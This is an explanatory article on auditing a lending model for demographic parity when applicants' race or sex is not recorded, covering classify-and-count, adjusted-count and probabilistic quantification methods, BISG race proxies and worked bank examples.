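# Estimating a deployed model's demographic parity without recorded protected attributes: adjusted counts and EM prevalence estimation

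## How group approval rates can be computed from group prevalence

A model satisfies demographic parity, a fairness criterion for automated decisions, when the same share of every demographic group receives the favourable decision, such as a loan or a job interview. The criterion is also called statistical parity or independence, because it requires the decision to be statistically independent of group membership. An organisation that records its applicants' sex or race can check for parity by counting the favourable decisions in each group, but many organisations hold no such records and have to estimate the shares. One family of estimation methods comes from quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates how common a class is in a set of unlabelled items.

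Take a bank whose classifier recommends loan applications for approval or rejection. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, introduce the problem with this case, taking African-American applicants as group 1 and White applicants as group 0. The bank's classifier is the audited model, and the share of a group's members whom it approves is the group rate. The quantity of interest is the difference:

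demographic parity gap = group rate of group 1 − group rate of group 0

The gap is 0 at parity, −1 when the model approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, and +1 in the reverse case. Fabris and colleagues call the gap demographic disparity.

A nonzero gap means that the groups' approval rates differ, which can result from discrimination or from differences between their applicants in income, debts and other factors that affect repayment. Equal approval rates do not prove fair treatment either, since a bank could select carefully among one group's applicants and carelessly among the other's while approving the same share of each.

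The legal weight of unequal approval rates is disputed in the United States. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long contained an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed the test in a final rule of April 2026 and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community lenders and developers challenged the agency's changes to the regulation in federal court in October 2026.

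### Why the group labels are missing

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a US creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction, with some exceptions. Lenders must request some of this information for loans secured on the applicant's home, and certain small-business lenders must collect it too. Any creditor may also ask for it to self-test its compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. A bank can therefore have demographic records for its mortgage applicants but none for its credit card applicants.

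Even where the law allows companies to record protected attributes, they often don't, out of habit or caution. Fabris and colleagues point to privacy-by-design standards, the principle of storing as little personal data as possible, and the fear of bad press. They also cite a survey of industry practitioners, most of whom said that tools for auditing fairness without individual demographic records would be very useful.

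An organisation that uses quantification can lack the protected attribute only for the deployed population, meaning the people the audited model has decided on. Every quantification method learns the link between features and group membership from examples, so the organisation must have both the features and the group of some other set of people, called the auxiliary sample. This sample could come from a voluntary customer survey.

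### Three data sets and two classifiers

The bank's audit involves three sets of people, and the bank knows different things about each.

| Data set | What the bank knows about each person | What the set is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of the audited model | Features and outcome (repaid or defaulted) | Training the audited model, before any audit |
| Auxiliary sample, usually small | Features and group membership | Training and correcting the estimator |
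| Deployed population | Features and the audited model's decision | The people whose gap the bank wants to know |

Group membership appears in only one row. For the estimator, the auxiliary sample is the training set and the deployed population is the test set. The estimation does not directly use the data on which the bank trained its lending model.

There are also two classifiers, which are easy to confuse because both take the same features as input. The audited model predicts whether an applicant will repay, and its output determines whether the applicant gets the loan. The attribute classifier predicts whether an applicant belongs to group 1 and is used only for the audit. In this literature, the error rates of "the classifier" are usually those of the attribute classifier.

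Neither classifier receives group membership as an input. The audited model can still approve the groups at different rates, because postcode, occupation and many other features correlate with membership, and several weak correlations together can provide a good deal of information about it. The attribute classifier depends on the same correlations, and could not learn to predict membership if no recorded feature were related to it.

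The bank could measure the gap by running the audited model on the auxiliary sample, where it knows everyone's group, if that sample were a large random draw from the deployed population. It rarely is, because the people who answer a voluntary survey may differ from those who do not, and the pool of applicants changes from year to year. The gap in the auxiliary sample may therefore differ from the gap in the deployed population. Quantification methods are meant for cases where the groups' shares differ between the two sets, but they need other things to stay the same. The most important of these, under the assumption called label shift, is how features are distributed within each group.

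### From prevalence to group rates

A group's approval rate is the proportion of its applicants that the model approves. The bank cannot calculate this rate directly for group 1 because it does not know which applicants belong to the group. It can, however, separate the approved applicants from the rejected ones and estimate the share of each set that belongs to group 1, which is the group's prevalence in that set. Bayes' rule converts the prevalences in these two sets, called decision strata, into approval rates for the groups.

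The derivation is short. By the definition of conditional probability,

group rate = share of all applicants who are both in the group and approved ÷ share of all applicants who are in the group

The numerator equals the prevalence of the group among the approved multiplied by the approval share, which is the fraction of all applicants whom the model approved. The denominator adds up the group's members from both strata. Hence

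group rate = (prevalence among approved × approval share) ÷ (prevalence among approved × approval share + prevalence among rejected × rejection share)

The bank knows the approval and rejection shares exactly from its own records. The audit therefore only needs to estimate the prevalence of group 1 among the approved and among the rejected. Since there are two groups, subtracting each of these prevalences from 100% gives the corresponding figure for group 0.

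Suppose 10,000 people applied and the model approved 4,000 of them. Suppose also that group 1 makes up 10% of the approved and 40% of the rejected, though the bank does not know this. Filling in the numbers of people gives:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total | Group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 400 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 14.3% |
| Group 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 7,200 | 50.0% |
| All | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 40.0% |

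The demographic parity gap is 0.143 − 0.500 = −0.357. The bank can see only the first three figures in the bottom row, from which it can calculate the overall approval rate.

A little algebra shows what drives the gap. Write *a* for the approval share, *u* for the prevalence of group 1 among the approved, *v* for its prevalence among the rejected, and *p* = *au* + (1 − *a*)*v* for its prevalence among all applicants. The two group rates are then *au*/*p* and *a*(1 − *u*)/(1 − *p*), and subtracting the second from the first gives

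gap = (*u* − *v*) × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

In the example, *u* − *v* is −0.30 and its multiplier is 0.24 ÷ 0.2016, about 1.19, so the gap is again −0.357. The gap always has the same sign as *u* − *v*, and it is zero exactly when group 1 is equally common among the approved and the rejected.

Some papers report the difference in prevalence itself. In *Measuring Fairness under Unawareness via Quantification*, a shorter account of the same work, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues define demographic disparity as a group's prevalence among the rejected minus its prevalence among the approved. For group 1 here, that difference is +0.30, while the gap in group approval rates is −0.357. Both measures are zero under the same conditions, but otherwise they differ in size, and a disadvantage for group 1 is positive in the first and negative in the second. Readers comparing published figures therefore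 need to check which measure each one uses.

The multiplying factor also affects accuracy, because it is larger when the group is rare. If the bank estimated the prevalence among the approved at 12% instead of the true 10%, the estimated gap would be −0.328, which is fairly close to the true gap. If group 1 were instead only 1% of the approved and 3% of the rejected, its approval rate would be 18.2%, against 40.5% for group 0, a gap of −0.223. Overestimating the prevalence among the approved by the same two percentage points would then give 3% in both strata, and the estimated gap would be zero.

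Fabris and colleagues state the idea more generally. Their first proposition is that an auditor can compute the usual observational measures of group fairness, those that compare groups on decisions and actual outcomes, by estimating the attribute's prevalence in particular subsets of the deployed population. They write out the proof for the true positive rate gap, which is the difference between groups in the approval rate of people who would repay. A group's true positive rate equals the share of all would-be repayers whom the model approved, multiplied by the group's prevalence among approved repayers and divided by its prevalence among all would-be repayers.

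That calculation needs an outcome label for every applicant as well as the prevalence estimates. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Fabris and colleagues assume in their proof that outcomes are known, describe missing outcomes as an open problem, and limit their detailed study to demographic parity, which requires only the decisions.

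### Estimating prevalence without identifying individuals

Quantification is the task of training a predictor, called a quantifier, to estimate the prevalence of each class in a set of unlabelled items. A quantifier takes the whole set as input and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class. An analyst with 100,000 posts about a political candidate might use one to estimate the percentage that are favourable, without needing to know which ones. Epidemiologists similarly sometimes want the frequency of a cause of death in a region rather than a diagnosis for each person.

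A classifier, by contrast, labels each item, and its users judge it by how many labels are right. A classifier that makes fewer errors can still give a worse estimate of prevalence. Of the 4,000 approved applicants in the example, 400 belong to group 1. Suppose one attribute classifier misses 100 of those 400 and wrongly assigns 100 members of group 0 to group 1. It makes 200 mistakes but puts the correct number of people, 400, in group 1. A second classifier misses 100 members of group 1 and makes no other mistakes. It makes half as many errors, but it puts only 300 people in group 1, a prevalence of 7.5% instead of the true 10%. Combined with the true prevalence among rejected applicants, this estimate would change the gap in approval rates from −0.357 to −0.396.

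Fabris and colleagues think quantifiers suit the audit because it requires only a count of group members, so nobody needs to find out which applicants belong to group 1. Their definition of a quantifier includes a classifier whose predictions are simply added up, but they call only those methods "quantification-based" that estimate prevalence directly, for instance by correcting the count for known errors.

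Their full procedure for the bank runs as follows.

1. Run the audited model on the auxiliary sample, so that the sample splits into people the model would approve and people it would reject.
2. Train one quantifier on the first part and a second quantifier on the other. Fabris and colleagues expected two specialised quantifiers to do better than a single one for everybody.
3. Split the deployed population by the decisions the model has made.
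4. Apply the first quantifier to the approved and the second to the rejected, which gives the two prevalence estimates.
5. Smooth each estimate slightly, by adding to the stratum one imaginary person whose group membership is divided in the proportions found in the matching part of the auxiliary sample.
6. Put the smoothed estimates and the known approval share into the formula for the group rates, and subtract.

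The smoothing prevents division by zero, which would otherwise occur if both quantifiers estimated a group's prevalence as 0%. Including one imaginary person among 4,000 has little other effect.

For the first step, the bank needs access to the audited model and to every feature the model uses for the people in the auxiliary sample. The method therefore suits an internal audit better than an outside one. Fabris and colleagues also assume that the model's output becomes the decision without human review. If loan officers overrule some recommendations, the formula still holds for the final decisions, but the bank can no longer reproduce those decisions by running the model on the auxiliary sample. It can instead audit the model's recommendations.

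The procedure also works for more than two groups, and one possible summary is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, have since applied quantification to the fairness of search rankings, also with several groups. Every version requires choosing a quantifier for steps 2 and 4, and the obvious first choice is to train an attribute classifier and count its predictions.

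## Why counting predicted group labels gives the wrong gap

Counting the attribute classifier's predictions gives the plain count, known in the quantification literature as classify and count (CC):

plain count = number of people labelled as group 1 ÷ number of people in the set

How far this differs from the true prevalence depends on two error rates. The true positive rate is the share of group 1's members whom the classifier labels as group 1, and the false positive rate is the share of group 0's members whom it labels as group 1. Suppose the bank's attribute classifier has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, both among approved applicants and among rejected ones.

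Among the 4,000 approved applicants, the classifier correctly labels 280 of the 400 members of group 1 and mislabels 720 of the 3,600 members of group 0 as group 1. It therefore puts 1,000 people, or 25%, in group 1, although the true share is 10%. Among the 6,000 rejected applicants, it correctly labels 1,680 members of group 1 and again mislabels 720 members of group 0. The total is 2,400 people, or 40%, which matches the true share.

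| | Approved | Rejected | Total | Estimated group rate | True group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled group 1 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 3,400 | 29.4% | 14.3% |
| Labelled group 0 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 6,600 | 45.5% | 50.0% |

The estimated gap is −0.160, less than half the true gap of −0.357.

The count is right for the rejected applicants only because the classifier's errors cancel. It misses 720 members of group 1 and counts 720 members of group 0 as group 1. Among the approved applicants, it misses 120 and wrongly adds 720, so the count is 600 too high. If the true prevalence is *p*, the plain count gives 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.5*p*, which equals *p* only when *p* is 40%. A difference of 30 percentage points between the strata therefore shrinks to 15. More applicants would not help, because the same error rates would produce the same shares.

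The estimated gap shrinks because each labelled group includes people from the other group. Of the 3,400 people labelled as group 1, 1,440 (42.4%) belong to group 0, and of the 6,600 labelled as group 0, 840 (12.7%) belong to group 1. The two percentages sum to 55.1%, and the estimated gap is smaller than the true one by that fraction: −0.357 × (1 − 0.551) = −0.160. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) derive this rule in *ℓBISG* for race predicted from names and addresses. It requires the classifier's errors to be unrelated to the decision within each true group. The bank's classifier meets that condition because its error rates are the same in both strata.

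### Errors that depend on the decision

When the errors do depend on the decision, the plain count can exaggerate the gap instead. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a hypothetical lender that approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood and nobody in a low-income one. The auditor knows only where applicants live, so labels each one with the neighbourhood's majority group.

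| Neighbourhood | Group 0 | Group 1 | Approved | Label for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | 100 | Group 0 |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | 0 | Group 1 |

The lender approves 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, so the true gap is 40 percentage points. The predicted labels give approval rates of 100% for group 0 and 0% for group 1, a gap of 100 points. The labels are right for 70% of each group, but the 30 mislabeled members of group 1 are the 30 who got loans. The attribute classifier's true positive rate for group 1 is therefore 0 among the approved and 1 among the rejected.

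In Chen and colleagues' other example, a lender favours group 1 within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of group 1 and 70% of group 0 in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the low-income one. Group 1's overall approval rate is still 10 points lower, because most of its members live in the low-income neighbourhood. With predicted labels, the gap appears to be 46 points. Group 1 members in the high-income neighbourhood are counted as group 0, which raises group 0's apparent approval rate, while group 0 members in the low-income neighbourhood are counted as group 1, which lowers group 1's.

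These examples illustrate the two sources of error in what Chen and colleagues call the thresholded estimator. It assigns a person to a group when the predicted probability of membership exceeds a chosen threshold of at least one half, leaves out anyone who falls short for both groups, and then compares approval rates between the labelled groups. With geography as the proxy, their theorem traces the bias to

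- differences in approval between members of different groups who live in the same kind of neighbourhood, and
- differences in approval between members of the same group who live in different kinds of neighbourhood.

The classifier's error rates determine how much each difference affects the estimate. The estimator overstates the disadvantage if the disadvantaged group does at least as well as its neighbours, people in areas dominated by the advantaged group do at least as well as members of their own group elsewhere, and at least one of these differences is not zero. It understates the disadvantage if all the differences run the other way. If some run each way, the direction of the error depends on their sizes, which an auditor cannot observe without group labels.

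### The probabilistic count

Most attribute classifiers produce a probability before they produce a label, and the labelling step adds an error of its own. If 100 people each have a 30% chance of belonging to group 1, about 30 of them do, but a classifier that picks the likelier group for each person counts none. The probabilistic count, or probabilistic classify and count (PCC), skips the labels and averages the probabilities:

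probabilistic count = sum of the predicted probabilities of belonging to group 1 ÷ number of people in the set

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, measured the labelling error in a commercial file of US voters. Among about 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, labelling each voter with their most likely race undercounted African Americans by 28.2%. Errors in the predicted probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of that shortfall, and converting the probabilities to labels accounted for the other 11.9. Dong and colleagues also prove that the conversion distorts the count even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, unless every probability is 0 or 1. For Florida voters, Chasalow and colleagues found that labels overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while average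 probabilities understated it by 1.4.

However, getting a group's overall share right is easier than getting the gap right. Suppose the bank's attribute classifier gives a 57.6% probability of being in group 1 to everyone it labels as group 1, and 12.7% to everyone else. These are the true shares of group 1 in the two sets, so the probabilities are calibrated for the applicants as a whole, and they add up to the correct total of 2,800 members. But summed over the approved applicants alone, they give 958 members, when there are only 400. The estimated approval rates are then 34.2% for group 1 and 42.2% for everyone else. The estimated gap is −0.080, which is further from the truth than the plain count's −0.160.

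Chen and colleagues explain this kind of error with a formula. They propose a weighted estimator, in which each person counts towards a group's approval rate in proportion to the probability of belonging to it. As the number of people grows, its error for a group settles at

bias of the group rate = − E[Cov(decision, membership | proxy)] ÷ the group's share of the population

The decision is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, membership is 1 for people in the group and 0 for everyone else, and the proxy is the information the auditor uses to predict membership. The covariance is computed among people with the same proxy value, then averaged over the population. It is positive where the lender approves group members more often than others with the same proxy value, and negative where it approves them less often.

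In the bank's case, the proxy is the classifier's two-valued output. The model approved 14.3% of true group 1 members and 50% of everyone else, both among the 3,400 people labelled as group 1 and among the 6,600 labelled as group 0. The average covariance is −0.056. Dividing by group 1's share of 0.28 and changing the sign gives a bias of +0.199, which is the difference between the estimated 34.2% and the true 14.3%. The probabilistic count treats members and non-members with the same proxy value as equally likely to be approved, so the estimate leaves out any difference between their approval rates.

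Fabris and colleagues prove in their second proposition that the estimators of Chen and colleagues are equivalent to the two counts. If we put the plain count into the formula for the group rates, the numerator is the number of approved people labelled as group 1 and the denominator is the number of all people labelled as group 1, each divided by the number of applicants. Their ratio is the approval rate among people labelled as group 1, which is the thresholded estimator with a threshold of one half. The probabilistic count gives the approved applicants' summed probabilities divided by everyone's summed probabilities, which is the weighted estimator. This equivalence ignores the slight smoothing and assumes a single attribute classifier for both strata. Results about either pair of methods therefore apply to the other.

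### When the probabilistic count is right

The bias disappears if, among people with the same proxy value, the decision is unrelated to group membership. This can happen even when the gap is large. The first lender's decision depends only on the neighbourhood, so weighting each resident by the neighbourhood's true 70:30 split gives the correct approval rates of 70% and 30%. The lender that favours group 1 within neighbourhoods violates the condition, and the weighted estimate of its gap is 18.4 points instead of 10.

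An organisation auditing its own model can often meet the condition by giving the attribute classifier all of the model's input features. The model's decision is a fixed function of those features, so people with identical features get identical decisions and the covariance is zero. The condition can fail for an outside auditor who knows only names and addresses, or when loan officers overrule the model for reasons missing from the bank's records.

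The probabilities also have to be correct for the deployed population and for small enough subgroups of it. The 57.6% and 12.7% above were correct on average but wrong within each decision stratum. For example, only 28% of the approved people labelled as group 1 belonged to it. A classifier that gave the true probability for every combination of features would avoid this error. Training a separate classifier on each decision stratum, as in Fabris and colleagues' procedure, also makes the probabilities take the decision into account.

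Probabilities calibrated on the auxiliary sample may be miscalibrated for the bank's applicants. Suppose half of the auxiliary sample belonged to group 1 and the classifier had the same error rates in both sets. Then 77.8% of the people it labels as group 1 in the auxiliary sample would be members, compared with 57.6% among the applicants. Averaging probabilities learned from that sample would give an estimate of 44% for group 1's share of applicants instead of 28%. The learned probabilities remain valid for the applicants under covariate shift, where people with the same features have the same chance of belonging to the group in both sets.

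### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on public US mortgage records for 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' self-reported race. About 17 million records had the necessary race, location and outcome data. The public files omit surnames, so location was the only proxy for race. Each applicant's probability of belonging to a racial group was that group's share of the adult population in the applicant's census tract, a small area defined by the Census Bureau.

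The thresholded estimator overstated the gap in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Its estimate was close to the true rate for White applicants but too low for the other two groups. It labelled people Black or Hispanic only if they lived in tracts where that group predominated, and Black and Hispanic applicants in those tracts had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. The weighted estimator understated the same gaps because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

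The choice of threshold made a large difference. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%, and also increased the overstatement. Chen and colleagues still caution against concluding that low thresholds are better. At 0.5, differences within tracts lowered the estimate while differences between tracts raised it, and the two effects partly cancelled because of the particular data used. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who were less residentially segregated from White applicants, the thresholded estimator was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while the weighted estimator was only slightly too low.

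An auditor who knew that both biases ran in these directions could conclude that the true gap lies between the two estimates. But in the bank example, both counts understate the gap. Methods for calculating a defensible range instead start from explicit assumptions.

### Race proxies from surnames and addresses

Much of the evidence about these errors comes from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard method of predicting race in the United States when records omit it. In the terms used here, BISG is an attribute classifier built from census tables, so it needs no auxiliary sample of its own. For a person with a given surname and address, it computes

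probability of a race ∝ share of people with that surname who are of that race × share of that race's population living in that area

and rescales the results so that they add up to 100% across races. Suppose that half the people with some surname are Black and half are White, and that an area is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. The products are in the ratio 4 to 1, so a resident with that surname has an 80% probability of being Black.

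The calculation assumes that the census tables describe the people under study, and that surname and address are independent among people of the same race. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that broad categories make the second assumption less plausible. The census category "Asian" combines people of Indian, Chinese, Filipino and other origins, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. The Census Bureau also publishes racial shares only for surnames that occur at least 100 times, so BISG has only geography to predict the race of people with rarer surnames. Even so, researchers generally find BISG's probabilities accurate and well calibrated.

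The CFPB used BISG in a case against a large auto lender that ended in a $98 million penalty. Critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities, and Chen and colleagues wrote their analysis partly to explain why it might. In insurance, Colorado's draft testing framework and a New York circular letter both allow for inferring race statistically.

Even good race probabilities can give the wrong gap, because surname and location rarely capture everything that links race to an outcome. McCartan and colleagues prove that if a lender approves Black applicants less often than White applicants at every combination of surname and location, the weighted estimator understates the gap. In North Carolina's voter file, the true difference between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular estimator based on BISG alone put it at 24.1. McCartan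 and colleagues' method yields 48.5 from the same probabilities. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome given race and location, rather than that race is unrelated to the outcome given surname and location. This assumption is often more plausible, though it fails if decision-makers discriminate by name.

Regulators and insurers often fit a regression, which estimates the difference between groups after allowing for factors such as age. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) studied regressions that treat predicted race labels as true. They prove that, apart from random noise and any link between the labelling errors and the outcome, the coefficient for each labelled group is a weighted average of the true effects of all the groups whose members received that label. Where most people are White, White people mislabelled as members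 of minorities pull the minority coefficients towards the White baseline.

To measure the effect, they matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age group and sex. They labelled each voter with the most likely race according to BIFSG, a version of BISG that also uses first names. Of the voters who had reported their race as Black, about 65% were labelled Black and 32% were labelled White. The table gives the difference in monthly premium from White voters, in dollars, before adjusting for other factors.

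| Group | Reported race | Mixing of groups alone | Predicted race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race, so that only the mixing of groups could affect the result. Both differences shrank, as in the bank example. With the actual premiums, the labels overstated the Black–White difference by 29% and slightly understated the Hispanic–White one. BIFSG tends to give people the most common race in their ZIP code, so its errors followed geography. The errors were still correlated with premiums after adjustment for the ZIP code's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment. The distortion remained when age, sex and these economic measures were added to the premium regression, with a Black–White difference of $1.74 using reported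 race and $2.27 using predicted race.

Using probabilities instead of predicted labels in the regression can bring the estimated gap closer to the true one. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, compared the two approaches on 464,700 registered voters in one North Carolina county. The study predicted race from surname alone and compared turnout within precincts. Hispanic voters' turnout was 0.551 standard deviations below White voters' by reported race, 0.454 by predicted labels and 0.520 when the regression used probabilities. The figures for Asian voters were similar. However, the Black–White difference was only 0.076 by reported race, and it was estimated at 0.040 with labels and 0.011 with probabilities, which Kurbucz attributes to national surname tables that do not exactly fit one county.

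A regression on probabilities requires a different condition from the probabilistic count, which assumes that group membership gives no further information about the decision once the proxy is known. The regression assumes that the proxy gives no further information about the outcome once group membership and the other factors in the model are known. Surnames plausibly come close to meeting the regression's condition for turnout. But in Kurbucz's audit of incomes in a US census data set, the classifier predicted race from occupation and other features that themselves affect income, and two of the three estimated contrasts between racial groups were about seven times too large.

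The bank's classifier meets the regression's condition, since its error rates do not depend on the decision. The approval rate is 29.4% among people with a predicted probability of 57.6% and 45.5% among those with a predicted probability of 12.7%. The slope of the line through these two points is −0.160 ÷ 0.449 = −0.357, which is the true gap.

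## The adjusted count: correcting for the attribute classifier's errors

An auditor who knows the attribute classifier's error rates can work backwards from the plain count to the true prevalence. The people labelled as group 1 are members whom the classifier recognised and non-members whom it mislabelled. For any set of people, therefore,

plain count = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

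The auditor observes the plain count and can estimate both rates on the auxiliary sample. That leaves one unknown. Solving for it gives the adjusted count, or adjusted classify and count (ACC):

prevalence = (plain count − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the plain count the auditor would see if nobody belonged to group 1, and the true positive rate is the count if everybody did. The formula works out how far the observed count lies between these two extremes. For the bank the extremes are 20% and 70%, and the plain counts were 25% among the approved and 40% among the rejected:

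(0.25 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50 = 0.10

(0.40 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50 = 0.40

Both match the true prevalences, so the estimated gap is now −0.357 instead of the plain count's −0.160.

Tasche (2017) proves in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* that under label shift the adjusted count is Fisher consistent, meaning it gives exactly the right prevalence when applied to whole populations instead of samples. The group's prevalence may differ between the auxiliary sample and the deployed population, but the attribute classifier's error rates must not.

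### From disease tests to machine learning

The formula comes from epidemiology, where the classifier is a medical test. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, trace it back at least to Gart and Buck (1966), who compared screening tests with reference tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. They corrected it using the test's sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate), and epidemiologists now call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) describes its use in surveys of COVID-19 antibodies.

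*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study took a rapid HIV test and 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives a prevalence of 2.4%, which implies that about 7 of the 12 positive results were false.

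In machine learning, Damke and Hüllermeier credit Vucetic and Obradovic (2001) with first describing the correction as a quantification method. Forman (2005), who also gave quantification its name, derived the correction in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* for tasks such as estimating how many news articles about terrorism appear each month.

A medical test usually comes with error rates that someone else has measured, but the bank has to use the same small auxiliary sample both to train its attribute classifier and to measure the classifier's error rates.

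### The audit, step by step

Suppose 1,000 customers answer the bank's voluntary survey, and half of them belong to group 1. Fabris and colleagues' procedure, with the adjusted count as the quantifier, works as follows.

1. Run the audited model on the survey respondents and split them by its decisions. Suppose it would approve 500, of whom 200 belong to group 1, and reject 500, of whom 300 do.
2. Estimate the attribute classifier's error rates in each part by cross-validation. For ten-fold cross-validation, divide the 500 people into ten subsets, train a classifier on nine of them and use it to label the tenth. Repeat this until everyone has a label, then compare the labels with the recorded groups.
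3. Train the final attribute classifier for each part on all 500 people.
4. Split the deployed population by decision, apply the matching classifier to each stratum and count the labels. The plain counts are 25% and 40%.
5. Correct each count with the error rates from the matching part of the survey, and replace any result below 0 or above 1 with the nearer limit.
6. Smooth the results by adding the imaginary person to each stratum. Group 1 makes up 40% of the respondents whom the model would approve, so the prevalence among approved applicants becomes (400 + 0.4) ÷ 4,001, still 10.0%.
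7. Put both prevalences into the formula for the group rates and subtract, which gives −0.357.

The second step might produce these figures:

| Model's decision on respondents | Group 1 members labelled group 1 | Group 0 members labelled group 1 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 140 of 200 | 60 of 300 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reject | 210 of 300 | 40 of 200 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

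Among the respondents, the model approves 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, a gap of only −0.20. This difference does not affect the adjusted count, which takes only the error rates from the survey.

Cross-validation is necessary because classifiers usually do better on the examples they learned from than on new people. Suppose the bank tested its classifier on the training data and measured a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. These rates would overstate the classifier's accuracy, so the correction would be too small, giving corrected prevalences of 21.4% and 42.9% and an estimated gap of −0.228.

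Fabris and colleagues train a separate attribute classifier for each decision, but the correction also works with a shared one. Jaenich and colleagues note that training a classifier takes more work than measuring its error rates, which requires only making predictions and counting them. In their audit of search rankings, they train the classifier once and estimate a new correction for each query, using labelled documents that the same search engine retrieves for that query. The bank could likewise train one classifier on all 1,000 respondents, but it would still need separate error rates for the approved and the rejected, because a classifier's errors can depend on the decision.

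### Correcting probabilities instead of labels

The same argument applies to the probabilistic count. The average predicted probability in a set is a mixture of the average among members of group 1 and the average among everyone else, so

prevalence = (probabilistic count − average among non-members) ÷ (average among members − average among non-members)

This is the probabilistic adjusted count (PACC), which Fabris and colleagues credit to Bella and colleagues (2010). The two averages again come from cross-validation on the auxiliary sample.

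Take the classifier that gives a probability of 57.6% to people it labels as group 1 and 12.7% to everyone else. Members of group 1 receive 44.2% on average and non-members 21.7%. The average is 24.0% among the approved applicants and 30.7% among the rejected. Carrying one more digit, the corrected prevalences are

(0.2396 − 0.2171) ÷ 0.2246 = 0.10

(0.3070 − 0.2171) ÷ 0.2246 = 0.40

The uncorrected probabilities had given a gap of −0.080. The corrected ones again give −0.357.

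PACC does not need calibrated probabilities. If the bank's classifier had been trained on the survey, it would give probabilities of 77.8% and 27.3% instead of 57.6% and 12.7%. The corrected prevalences would still be 10% and 40%, because the same distortion affects the count and both averages. Forman rejected the probabilistic count because of this kind of miscalibration.

When a classifier produces only two different probabilities, PACC and the adjusted count always agree. With more than two, they can differ, because the adjusted count treats a person with a 51% probability like one with 99%, whereas PACC keeps the distinction. Damke and Hüllermeier note that this extra information can help, depending on the problem and the quality of the probabilities. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) treats both methods as cases of a more general "ratio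 estimator". In principle, any score computed from the features can replace the label or the probability, provided its average differs between the groups.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the classifier can confuse each group with every other, and the two error rates become a table. Suppose an attribute classifier for groups A, B and C has these rates:

| | Members of A | Members of B | Members of C |
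|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Labelled B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Labelled C | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Each row gives one equation. The share of people labelled B, for example, is 0.1 × prevalence of A + 0.6 × prevalence of B + 0.3 × prevalence of C. In matrix form,

**c** = **M** **p**

where **c** lists the plain counts, **M** is the table of error rates and **p** lists the unknown prevalences. If **M** has an inverse, the estimate is **p** = **M**⁻¹**c**. In a stratum that is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, the plain counts would be 56%, 27% and 17%, and solving the three equations recovers the true shares. The auditor does this for each decision stratum and then calculates every group's approval rate as before.

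The two-group formula can give wrong estimates when applied to each group in turn, with everyone else treated as non-members. The classifier labels 10% of A and 30% of C as B, so the false positive rate for B depends on the proportions of A and C among the non-members. If the three groups are equally common in the auxiliary sample, that rate is 20% there, and the formula puts B's prevalence at (0.27 − 0.20) ÷ 0.40, or 17.5%, instead of 30%. Rescaling the three estimates to add up to 100% gives 72% A, 21% B and 7% C.

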